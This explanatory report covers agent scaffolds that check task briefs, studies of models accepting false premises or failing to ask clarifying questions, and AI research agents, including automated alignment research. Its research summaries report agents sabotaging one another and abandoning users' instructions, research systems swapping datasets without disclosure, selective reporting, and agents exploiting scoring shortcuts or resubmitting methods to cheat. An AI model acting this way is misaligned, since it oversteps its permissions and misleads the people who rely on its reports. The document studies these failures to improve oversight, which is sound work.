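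Rahman and colleagues tested one remedy. They trained a small model, Scout, to find mistakes, had agents attempt each task several times, and used Scout to pick the most promising attempt. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the success rate rose from 81.8 to 90.2 percent. However, all the attempts at a task start from the same brief, so choosing among them can't correct an error in the brief itself.

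## Agent scaffolds that check the brief

To correct a bad brief, somebody has to compare it with the user's purpose or the facts, and a scaffold can include this check at four points.

An agent can ask the user a clarifying question before work starts. To do this, it needs the request, any relevant files, and a user who will answer. In the sales example, it could ask the manager whether the February and March totals count sales the same way. She might not know, but she could find out from finance.

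The scaffold can show the user its plan or task contract and wait for approval. Either document needs to state its assumptions. The manager would probably approve "break down the fall by region, product and campaign", since that is what she asked for. She would be more likely to question "we assume that the two monthly totals are comparable".

A worker that knows its subtask's purpose can send a stop-and-revise signal during the work. This pauses the team until someone authorized to change the brief has reconsidered it.

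A judge can compare the final result with what the user asked for. It needs the user's original words, in case the orchestrator changed the question, as CaptainAgent's manager sometimes did. The judge would also have to look at the accounts to discover that sales never fell.

### Meta-Agent: many checks, few against the request

*Meta-Agent* describes a scaffold with unusually many checks. It builds a team of agents from a task description. A language model first turns the description into a structured summary of the goal and constraints, with examples from the web. A planner then splits the task among a few agents and arranges them in a directed acyclic graph, so results never loop back.

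Each agent gets a contract that lists its inputs, the outputs it must produce, and things it must or must not do. After further web research, Meta-Agent writes the program for each agent and tests it. One test checks whether the program runs. In another, a model simulates the agent on sample inputs and checks the outputs against the contract. Depending on the type of failure, Meta-Agent rewrites the program, repeats the research or revises the plan.

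Once the team is at work, Meta-Agent passes on an agent's output only if it satisfies that agent's criteria. One published example is a function that should return "true" if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. Suppose the programming agent writes "at most" where the description requires "less than". If the agent that analyzed the description overlooked the difference, Meta-Agent reruns the analyst. If the analyst pointed it out, only the programmer has to try again. If no agent could plausibly fix the problem, Meta-Agent rebuilds part of the graph.

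The table compares Meta-Agent with AFlow, an earlier system that also designs agent workflows automatically. Both used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model.

| Benchmark | Subject | AFlow | Meta-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Programming | 94.7 | 96.0 |
| MBPP | Programming | 83.4 | 84.6 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 56.2 | 69.6 |
| DROP | Reading and calculation | 80.6 | 82.7 |
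| HotpotQA | Reading across several articles | 73.5 | 69.5 |
| Average | | 80.3 | 82.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the average comes from MATH. Without it, the averages are 85.1 and 85.3, a difference that could easily be noise because the scores are from single runs.

The checks seem to matter. On DROP, removing the verification of newly built agents lowered the score from 82.7 to 75.6. Removing web research lowered it to 77.2, removing planning to 79.2, and removing the initial analysis of the request to 80.3. Without verification, the team of agents did worse than a single model reasoning step by step, which scored 78.5.

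But most of these checks compare an agent's work with a contract that Meta-Agent wrote itself. In the team it built for competition mathematics, only the first agent, a classifier, receives the problem as the user wrote it. The classifier restates the problem in a "problem brief", which the solver and the verifier both work from. One published problem asks for f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0), where f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2). The answer is 2 + 5/3 + 1 = 14/3. If the classifier had copied f(0) as f(1), which equals −1, the solver would get 8/3, the verifier would get the same result by substituting the values, and the wrong answer would pass.

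The programming team is somewhat better protected. The coding agent receives the user's original text and must reproduce the function's first line and description exactly. The final verifier has a rule against changes to that first line, but it tests the function's behavior against rules and special cases that the analyst wrote. The analyst can't ask the user about an ambiguous description, so it has to choose a "safe resolution" and record it.

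In the reading team, the agent that works out the answer and the one that formats it both receive the user's question. This comes closest to having a final judge that sees the original request, although the formatter mainly checks the answer's format, for example that it is a number when it should be one.

Meta-Agent has no step for asking clarifying questions or getting approval, and when it signals that a plan is flawed, it makes a new plan for the same request. The benchmark questions were sound, so its scores don't show how it would handle a bad one. A designer could easily fix the copying problem by giving every verifier the user's text. The other reviews depend on whether models will flag a bad brief when given one.

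### Models that know better and proceed anyway

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested this with 300 false premises. One was that Tesla launched its Model S in 2008; the correct year is 2012. In one condition, a model received only a question containing the premise. In the other, the question was part of a routine task that included a sentence about the user's situation, a format or length, and an instruction such as "skip the intro" or "no disclaimers needed". DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the Tesla date when it received only the question, but when the user asked for a literature review passage, it described the car's "public debut" in 2008.

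The researchers tried up to ten versions of each task and counted a premise as accepted if the model treated it as fact in any of them. By that measure, the eight models accepted between 19 and 90 percent of the premises they had corrected when asked directly. The appendix also gives results for a single full task prompt per premise, which better show what happens when a model is given a task once.

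| Model | Corrected when asked directly | Of those, accepted in at least one task | Accepted in a single task, of all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 90% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 84% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92% | 81% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 83% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 31% | 4% |

The difference between the last two columns is large because a model that accepts a premise 30 percent of the time will very probably accept it at least once in ten attempts. The models also differ widely, so a scaffold that relies on its workers to object would do far better with Sonnet 4.5 than with Gemini 3 Flash, even though both usually correct a false premise when given it alone.

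The wording of the task strongly affected acceptance. Describing the user's situation made almost no difference, but a length limit or an instruction to stick to the request each raised acceptance by about ten percentage points on average. A prompt that included "no need to verify the basics" raised GPT-5.1's acceptance from 18 to 61 percent and Gemini's from 29 to 84 percent. Briefs from an orchestrator often look like these prompts, because they ask for short answers in a fixed format that can be combined with others. A designer can at least include a field for objections and avoid telling workers to skip checking the basics.

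These questions were about well-known facts, and the models could answer them from memory. A worker on the sales team would have to look up how a particular finance department counts returns, so its willingness to correct a premise would help only if it also had a reason to check.

A missing requirement can be harder to notice. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) tests models on 274 problems with either information removed or a conflict added. Several models did better when a number was missing than when a condition was. That fits the mathematical cases, where a statement with a missing condition usually still looked complete.

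### Asking for missing requirements

Coding agents have had the same trouble with incomplete briefs. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten 500 reports of software problems, leaving out details such as error messages. A simulated user had the full report and could answer questions. None of the six models asked anything unless the prompt told them to. When the prompt encouraged questions but left the decision to the model, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were good at distinguishing incomplete reports from complete ones, with accuracies of 89 and 84 percent. When it had to ask questions, Sonnet 4 solved 89 percent as many problems as it did with the full reports.

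The models from early 2026 could use missing information well when they were given it, but often didn't ask for it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps or contradictions that an agent can resolve only by asking. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91 percent of the database tasks within three attempts when it had the missing information from the start, but 39 percent when it had to decide for itself what to ask. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69 to 9 percent. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 67 to 1 percent on the same tasks, and it asked about only 27 percent of the gaps.

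An agent can't ask about a gap that it hasn't discovered. Opus 4.6 found 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks when it could examine the database, but 11 percent when it had only the task description. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" may look clear until the agent discovers that the database records only how long each stop took. Clarifying questions are therefore much more useful after the agent has investigated than at the start. Contradictions were an exception, since they were often visible in the description.

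*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 tasks based on real software jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each original client had paid at least $4,000. The agent first examined the files and could ask a simulated client any number of questions, then wrote the software without further help. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote software that passed every test in 67 tasks. The researchers also measured how often two weaker models succeeded without asking questions, and how often they succeeded when given the complete requirements.

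| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62 percent of the gap between the first and last columns for Luna and 52 percent for GLM. Some of the remaining gap came from misunderstanding. Across the nine models, agents made errors on 3 to 6 percent of the requirements that the client had fully explained when they had to explain them back. A scaffold can catch some of these errors by having the agent restate the requirements for the client to read.

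Timing is also a problem, because an interview at the start would miss requirements the client has not yet thought of. In the real conversations behind these tasks, clients had revealed an average of 69 percent of the later requirements by the end of the first quarter of the conversation. Some of the rest may have come up late because the client had not thought of them before.

All three studies used simulated users who had a complete and correct list of what they wanted. The studies are good tests of whether an agent finds missing requirements, but their users never confirm a false assumption, whereas the sales manager would wrongly say yes if an agent asked her whether sales had fallen.

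### Stopping halfway

A worker that finds a problem during the task also has to act on it. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, altered tasks so that no agent could properly complete them. In one, the user wants eleven records recovered, but only five ever existed. The agent had an official way to abandon the task and give its reason. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 altered command-line tasks, but it also stopped, gave the right reason and avoided inventing a result in only 26 of those 54, fewer than half. The other 28 were not all cases of carrying on regardless, since stopping for the wrong reason also counted as a failure.

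Obstacles that came to light only during the work were the hardest to handle. The researchers had a program search for a better scaffold, rewarding scaffolds both for stopping on impossible tasks and for finishing possible ones. The resulting scaffolds handled at least 65 percent of obstacles visible early, but only 44 percent of late ones on command-line tasks and 24 percent on customer-service tasks for an online shop. The 44 percent is a rough figure because the command-line set had only nine late obstacles. On new customer-service tasks, the agents handled none of the eleven late obstacles.

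One likely reason is that an agent has already committed to an approach by then. The scaffold can also push it back to the original task. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) describes a critic that works in a copy of the agent's environment. The critic is told to stop pursuing the task and check the work against the live data, without changing anything, for problems such as unmet requirements and obstacles. This design is good for exposing a false assumption because the critic can look things up. But the agent then receives the critique with a corrected next step and an instruction to continue with the original task. If the original task is the problem, following that instruction means ignoring the critique's main point.

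Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which three agents were each told to convert the same program to a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. The error was that the briefs conflicted, though each was reasonable by itself. Instead of reporting the conflict, the agents assumed sabotage. They killed each other's processes, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own malicious code.

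Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of 120 runs, while in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the conflict ended by force or not at all. In many of the truces, the agents worked out that their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to intervene, which is what a stop-and-revise signal should achieve. In several Mythos 5 runs, though, the agents held a speed contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their users' instructions. This ended the conflict, but nobody asked which language the users' organization needed. A scaffold should therefore specify which conflicts agents may settle and which they have to send to a person.

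### Would a skeptical agent help?

A common proposal is to add an agent whose job is to challenge the others. Two more of the experiments Anthropic published in August 2026 suggest that this would help in some situations and hurt in others.

In one test, an agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using only the reports of four scouts. The reports partly overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody had warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, but the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent. More skepticism would have helped them, because comparing the overlapping reports was enough to identify the liar.

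The other experiment tested groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. All four agents knew the facts that favored the worse option, but each fact showing that the other was better was known to only one agent. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85 percent of 400 discussions. Groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, though a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

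The sales team could easily end up in that second situation. Suppose three agents have seen only the monthly totals, and a fourth has also seen the finance note about returns. The three agree that sales fell, and all the figures the team shares support that conclusion. A skeptic without the note has no evidence against them and may well doubt the fourth agent instead, because its claim doesn't fit. Anthropic points out that the failures in the two experiments need opposite corrections, so making all agents more skeptical would reduce one and worsen the other. It didn't test teams with a designated skeptic, but the near-perfect result for a single agent suggests that giving one reviewer all the evidence would work better.

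A skeptic that runs on the same model as the workers may share their assumptions, as voters do when they have all read the same brief. In an early version of another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently named their branch of a shared project "mvp-game-loop".

Chen, Hayashi and colleagues tried a milder intervention, asking agents once, in neutral terms, to reconsider. On the customer-service tasks, 58 percent of the wrong judgments about whether a task was possible became right, and only 2.5 percent of the right ones became wrong. Some of the improvement may have come from evidence the agents found after their first judgment. On the command-line tasks, the same request corrected none of the runs in which the agent had failed to stop.

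Telling an agent that its work is wrong is riskier than asking a neutral question about it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests whether agents damage correct work after being told it is wrong. A skeptical agent that has to find fault every time would create many such situations. It would be safer to let the skeptical agent report that it found no problem, and to require evidence when it reports one.

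### The price of asking

Many of the questions agents ask are useless. In the tests by Trinh and colleagues, only 26 to 57 percent of the models' questions addressed a real gap. *Asking What Matters* (2026) finds that extra questions can waste the user's time without improving the software, because the answers add irrelevant material to what the agent has to read. *CONTRA* (2026) tries to keep only questions whose answers would change how the program behaves. That is a sensible rule for reviewing any root. For example, asking whether the two totals are comparable should come before asking whether the manager wants a bar chart, because the answer determines whether there should be a report at all.

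Questions also delay the work, mostly because people take time to answer. Li and colleagues had agents ask all their questions before coding, partly because clients may not be available throughout a long project. A scaffold can reduce the delay by letting workers continue with anything that doesn't depend on the answer.

False alarms are a bigger problem. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that a Llama model given an ordinary prompt disputed none of the questions with false premises. When the prompt told it to challenge premises, it disputed 74 percent of them, but also 57 percent of the sound questions. Qwen2.5-7B disputed 76 percent of the false premises and 78 percent of the sound questions, so its objections did not help identify false premises. When a small classifier selected which questions the Llama model should challenge, the model disputed 42 percent of the false premises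 and 14 percent of the sound questions.

Those are old, weak models, but their numbers show how the costs work out. Suppose that 5 percent of briefs contain a false premise and that the manager spends 15 minutes on each false alarm. If a false premise wastes two hours when nobody catches it, then the average time saved or lost per brief is:

| Reviewer | Two hours at stake | Ten hours at stake |
|---|---|---|
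| Challenges freely (74% and 57%) | 3.7 minutes lost | 14.1 minutes saved |
| Challenges selectively (42% and 14%) | 0.5 minutes saved | 10.6 minutes saved |

The indiscriminate reviewer does more harm than good on a small task, but it outperforms the selective reviewer on a large one, because missing a false premise is so damaging there. This assumes the manager takes every alarm seriously. The indiscriminate reviewer would send her about 15 false alarms for every real one, and she might soon stop reading them.

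Rewarding an agent only for stopping has a similar drawback. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues searched for a scaffold that was good at abandoning impossible tasks, ignoring its success on possible ones. The score on the command-line tasks used in the search rose from 45 to 94 percent. The same kind of search for customer service produced a scaffold that did no better than before on new impossible tasks, and its success on new possible ones fell from 59 to 28 percent.

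Approval has the opposite weakness, since a busy person can give it without reading. One user in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of complaints about delegating work to agents, spent a long time reviewing a plan because the agent kept proposing unnecessary parts, such as a new email service when one already existed. Someone with less patience would have clicked "approve". Suppose the manager reads half of the plans carefully and notices 60 percent of the false assumptions in those. She will catch 30 percent of all the false assumptions, but the record will show that she approved every plan she didn't correct. A judge that later treats her approval as evidence will be too confident in the 70 percent she missed.

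Even careful approval of a plan may not help if the agent doesn't follow it. In the same study, 11.5 percent of complaints (not of all tasks) were about agents that departed from the expected course of the work, such as a plan the user had approved. This is a good reason to give the final judge the approved plan as well as the original request.

Agents can also mistake silence for agreement. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* simulates users who don't correct an agent's wrong assumption but would answer if the agent asked. It is harder to answer a specific question without thinking than to approve a plan. The manager can approve a page of subtasks without considering returned goods, but to answer "Did finance deduct returns in both months?" she has to know or find out.

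## AI research agents: badly chosen tests and measures

An AI research agent takes a project from a first idea to a finished paper. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which wrote 166 papers about AI in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each.

FARS works in four stages. It first reads the literature and writes a proposal with a hypothesis, an experiment design and criteria for success. It then turns the proposal into an ordered list of tasks, such as running existing methods for comparison. Next it writes the code and runs the experiments. Finally it works out which claims the results support and writes the paper.

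The proposal is the root, and most later checks refer back to it. A reviewing agent approves an experiment plan if it is faithful to the proposal, and other checks compare the numbers in the paper with the saved results. Suppose the proposal tests a new kind of memory on a benchmark whose questions a model can answer without remembering anything. Even if the code has no bugs and the paper is honest, the result won't show whether the new memory works.

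FARS does review the proposal itself. One agent argues against weak ideas, and another accepts the draft, rejects it or asks for changes. But if drafts keep failing review, FARS goes ahead with the best one available.

### Four tests of AI scientists

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined how two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose tests and measures. They invented a task that neither system could have seen before, in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects rows of colored shapes. For example, the rule might accept a row if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol is red. The systems had to develop programs that learn the rule from examples.

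In the first test, the systems had to choose four benchmarks from 20 randomly named and ordered datasets. The only clue to a dataset's difficulty was an invented "best previous score", which was lower for harder datasets. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82 percent of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. Random picks would produce that result about once in 4,845 runs. Because the order was random, this didn't favor easy datasets, but in a real project whoever wrote the list would determine the choice. The AI Scientist v2 took 47 percent of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it saw the previous scores, and 18 percent when it didn't.

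The second test was for data leakage, which happens when a program learns from the examples meant for testing it. Luo and colleagues secretly made 20 or 30 percent of the test labels wrong, so a program that hadn't trained on the test data could score only about 80 or 70 percent. Neither system trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 scored above the limit in five of its 20 runs, reaching 100 percent in three of them, after replacing the dataset with a smaller or invented one. Its papers didn't always mention the replacement.

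The third test offered two equally good measures of success. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes:

score = (sum of the weights of correctly classified rows) / (sum of all weights)

One measure weights each row by its number of different shapes, so a program that is right about a row with four shapes and wrong about a row with one scores 4/5. The other measure weights each row by its number of different colors. The researchers corrupted the test labels so that scores would be lower on one measure than on the other, to see whether the systems would report only the higher score.

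The systems didn't pick whichever measure looked better, but their choices were arbitrary. When the task description listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when it looked worse. When the color measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. It made this choice while planning and then kept to it. The AI Scientist v2 used neither measure in 16 of 40 runs, reporting something else instead, such as training loss.

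Finally, Luo and colleagues tested for selective reporting by having each system choose the best of five finished experiments. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left the training and validation scores alone. A researcher should choose without looking at the test scores, since the highest of several is partly luck. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores before the reversal, but chose it 49 percent of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1 to 10 percent.

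A benchmark or metric that doesn't fit the question is a root-framing error if the system sets it in the plan, because every later stage takes it as given. Leakage and selective reporting arise later and can spoil a project with a good plan. So can switching the dataset or metric midway, which departs from the plan. The benchmark and metric tests show that the systems chose for reasons that had little to do with the question, but not how often they choose wrongly, since both metrics were valid.

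### Checking the paper or checking the logs

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find these problems. For each problem, it judged 200 projects, half with the problem and half without. The researchers planted some of the rarer problems by editing code and logs.

| Problem | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
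|---|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

From the paper alone, the reviewing model did about as well as a coin toss. Logs and code helped most with leakage, which a reviewer can find by reading how the program splits its data. They helped least with benchmark choice. The log shows when the system chose a benchmark, but the reviewer has to judge whether it suits the question. With the logs, the model caught 87 percent of bad choices but also objected to 42 percent of good ones. At those rates, if one project in ten had a badly chosen benchmark, only about 19 percent of the model's warnings would be right.

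The reviewer is an old model, and a newer one should do better. A later version of the study, cited in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), reports 53.7 percent accuracy from the paper alone and 81.5 percent with the other records. Accuracy from the paper alone has barely changed, probably because the paper often doesn't contain the evidence.

### Newer systems and audits of their papers

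In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field and told them to make "real, correct, useful progress". The researchers supplied no scientific ideas and had a fresh agent review every result. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and a proof assistant verified some of the results.

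That is much better than the record of the 2025 systems, although theoretical work avoids many of the choices an experiment requires. But correctness was only part of the brief, and Gusev and Bernal Neira don't yet know how much of the output is new. They estimate that a full review would take them months. A result can pass a check of every step and still be useless, much as Google DeepMind's Aletheia correctly proved theorems that Erdős hadn't asked about.

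The reviews of FARS come closer to separating wrong plans from wrong execution. Volunteers with research experience and access to the code, logs and raw results wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers. They described a flaw in the experiment's design, such as an unfair comparison, in 23 percent of the reviews and fabricated results in 7 percent. They complained more often that the evaluation covered too little (47 percent) or that the methods used for comparison were weak (30 percent).

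Poor planning therefore seems to have been a more common problem than fabrication. But the category that makes up the 23 percent also includes hiding unfavorable runs, which happens after planning, so the figure isn't a rate of root-framing errors. A language model sorted the comments into categories, and some papers had three reviews while others had one. Tang and colleagues also had an automated reviewer rate the papers. It gave them an average of 5.0 out of 10, compared with 3.2 from human reviewers.

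Two of the 75 papers audited in *ScientistOne* (2026) show the difference more clearly. One reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark that runs from 0 to 1. The system had reported its own number instead of the benchmark's score, and running the official scoring program exposed the mistake because the submitted code didn't produce a valid solution. The other paper reported a score of 0.697, which the scoring program confirmed, but its code exploited a gap between what the program checks and what the benchmark should measure. Two other systems, including one built by the audit's own team, found the same gap, and running the scoring program again would have confirmed all three scores.

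A research agent can also inherit a bad measure without exploiting it. SciCode is a benchmark of scientific programming problems with tests written by scientists. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that an expert audit of SciCode found contradictory instructions, reference answers that nobody could reproduce, and tests strict enough to reject correct solutions. An agent that tried to raise its SciCode score might have to make correct code worse.

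### Whether experiments can correct the measure in alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. If AI agents take over much of this research, a badly chosen measure could lead a developer to believe a dangerous system is safe and release it. Researchers disagree about how well experiments would catch such mistakes.

Carlsmith's April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. In "number go up" research, they check whether a score has improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether its explanation predicts new results. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall safety strategy, they have no decisive experiment or proof and can only think and argue.

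Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the first two. Researchers can inspect an AI model's internals and repeat experiments at computer speed, which biologists can't do with a brain. He expects conceptual work to be harder to judge, but thinks automated experiments could help there too, by testing oversight methods on questions with known answers.

Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful. They give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light traveled. A whole field rested on this mistaken assumption, and physicists abandoned it only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They could be wrong for decades without serious harm. In alignment, the observation that refutes a safety assessment might be a catastrophe caused by a system already in use. Researchers can't safely test a powerful system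 by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on substitutes such as tests of honesty.

Carlsmith accepts that this test is off limits, but replies that people often predict behavior they haven't tested. For example, someone can hand an acquaintance a knife for the first time and be confident that the acquaintance won't stab him. That is a good answer if the evidence comes from similar enough situations, but whether it does is one of the judgments that Bowkis and colleagues fear people will get wrong. A reader commenting online on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* added that work on making AI more capable is eventually judged by objective measures such as revenue, while people can evaluate alignment only with their own fallible judgment.

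Two experiments with Claude agents provide evidence for both sides. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. They measured the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

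If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 75, and a student trained on correct labels 80, the PGR is 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days.

On mathematics problems, however, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could score well without using the weak teacher. On programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked. These tricks raised the PGR but gave no evidence about how to supervise a smarter system. Some also passed a test on harder problems, which was meant to catch methods that worked only on the original data. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks. They used a third task, judging chat responses, for the main contest because it was harder to cheat on.

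Wen and colleagues also tried one of the better methods, with a PGR of 0.78, on Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. The experiment shows that researchers can detect when success on a measure fails to carry over, if they have a more realistic test to run. It doesn't prove that the measure was wrong, because Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method badly.

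Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, found stronger support for Carlsmith's view. Their agents worked on ten known problems, such as deception and agreeing with users' false beliefs, and tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks for each. Each method's overall score was a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90 percent of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none on a third got zero instead of the 60 percent an ordinary average would give. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. When agents optimized just one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize.

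So experiments can correct a narrow measure if several other measures of the same thing exist. But people chose the ten problems and the benchmarks, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that their agents would have nothing to improve if nobody had yet learned to measure a problem. The worries of Bowkis and colleagues are most convincing for such problems, because the failure that nobody can measure may be the one that matters most.

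### Root reviews for research

Preregistration means writing down the hypothesis, the measure and the planned analysis before seeing any results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner built a version of this into their system. Each agent wrote a short paper without results, and the system froze it before training began. A monitor rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper. This makes it hard to change the plan after seeing the results, and would have exposed many of the swapped datasets and metrics in the Luo study.

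But preregistration, like a task contract, can preserve a mistaken plan, so someone has to question the plan before it is frozen. *Tampered ML* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of review. It takes experiment proposals from published papers, plants a flaw in a copy of each, and tests whether language models can judge the design before anyone runs the experiment.

A small experiment can also test the premise before a full training run. Wen and colleagues found that a fixed sequence of steps led agents to start full training runs on untested ideas. Agents that could choose their own steps tended to run a quick, small test first and continued only if the premise held.

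Another useful check is a baseline that should fail. For the memory benchmark, this could be a model with its memory switched off, and for weak-to-strong training, a method that ignores the weak teacher. If the baseline scores well, the benchmark measures something other than what it was meant to. But somebody has to think of the right baseline, and Wen and colleagues didn't foresee their agents' shortcuts. Before the main group of agents starts, having a separate group look for ways to score well without doing the task might help.

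A second team can design its own test. It should receive the purpose of the research but not the first team's metric, or it may build another version of the same test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so that benchmark was no longer a fully independent test of the winners. They therefore also tested the winners in simulated conversations of one, three and five turns, where the methods reduced nearly all the problems.

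Both tests were independent of the agents but not of the researchers, who had defined each problem. They defined sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief. A model that kept to the facts when users disagreed but praised every bad business plan might do well on every test built around that definition. A second team of agents might also miss this gap if it ran on the same model as the first. In this study, 98 percent of the methods that agents proposed for sycophancy used the same basic approach.

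Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the logs and code of AI-run research. Reviewers can then see which benchmarks a system considered, when it chose one, and how many experiments it left out of the paper. They can also see whether it resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of the 39 involved this kind of resubmission.

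Agents already produce work faster than people can review it. A reviewer with only an hour should probably start with the proposal and the log entries in which the system chose its benchmark and metric. If the benchmark can't be used to answer the research question, the reviewer doesn't need to check the rest.
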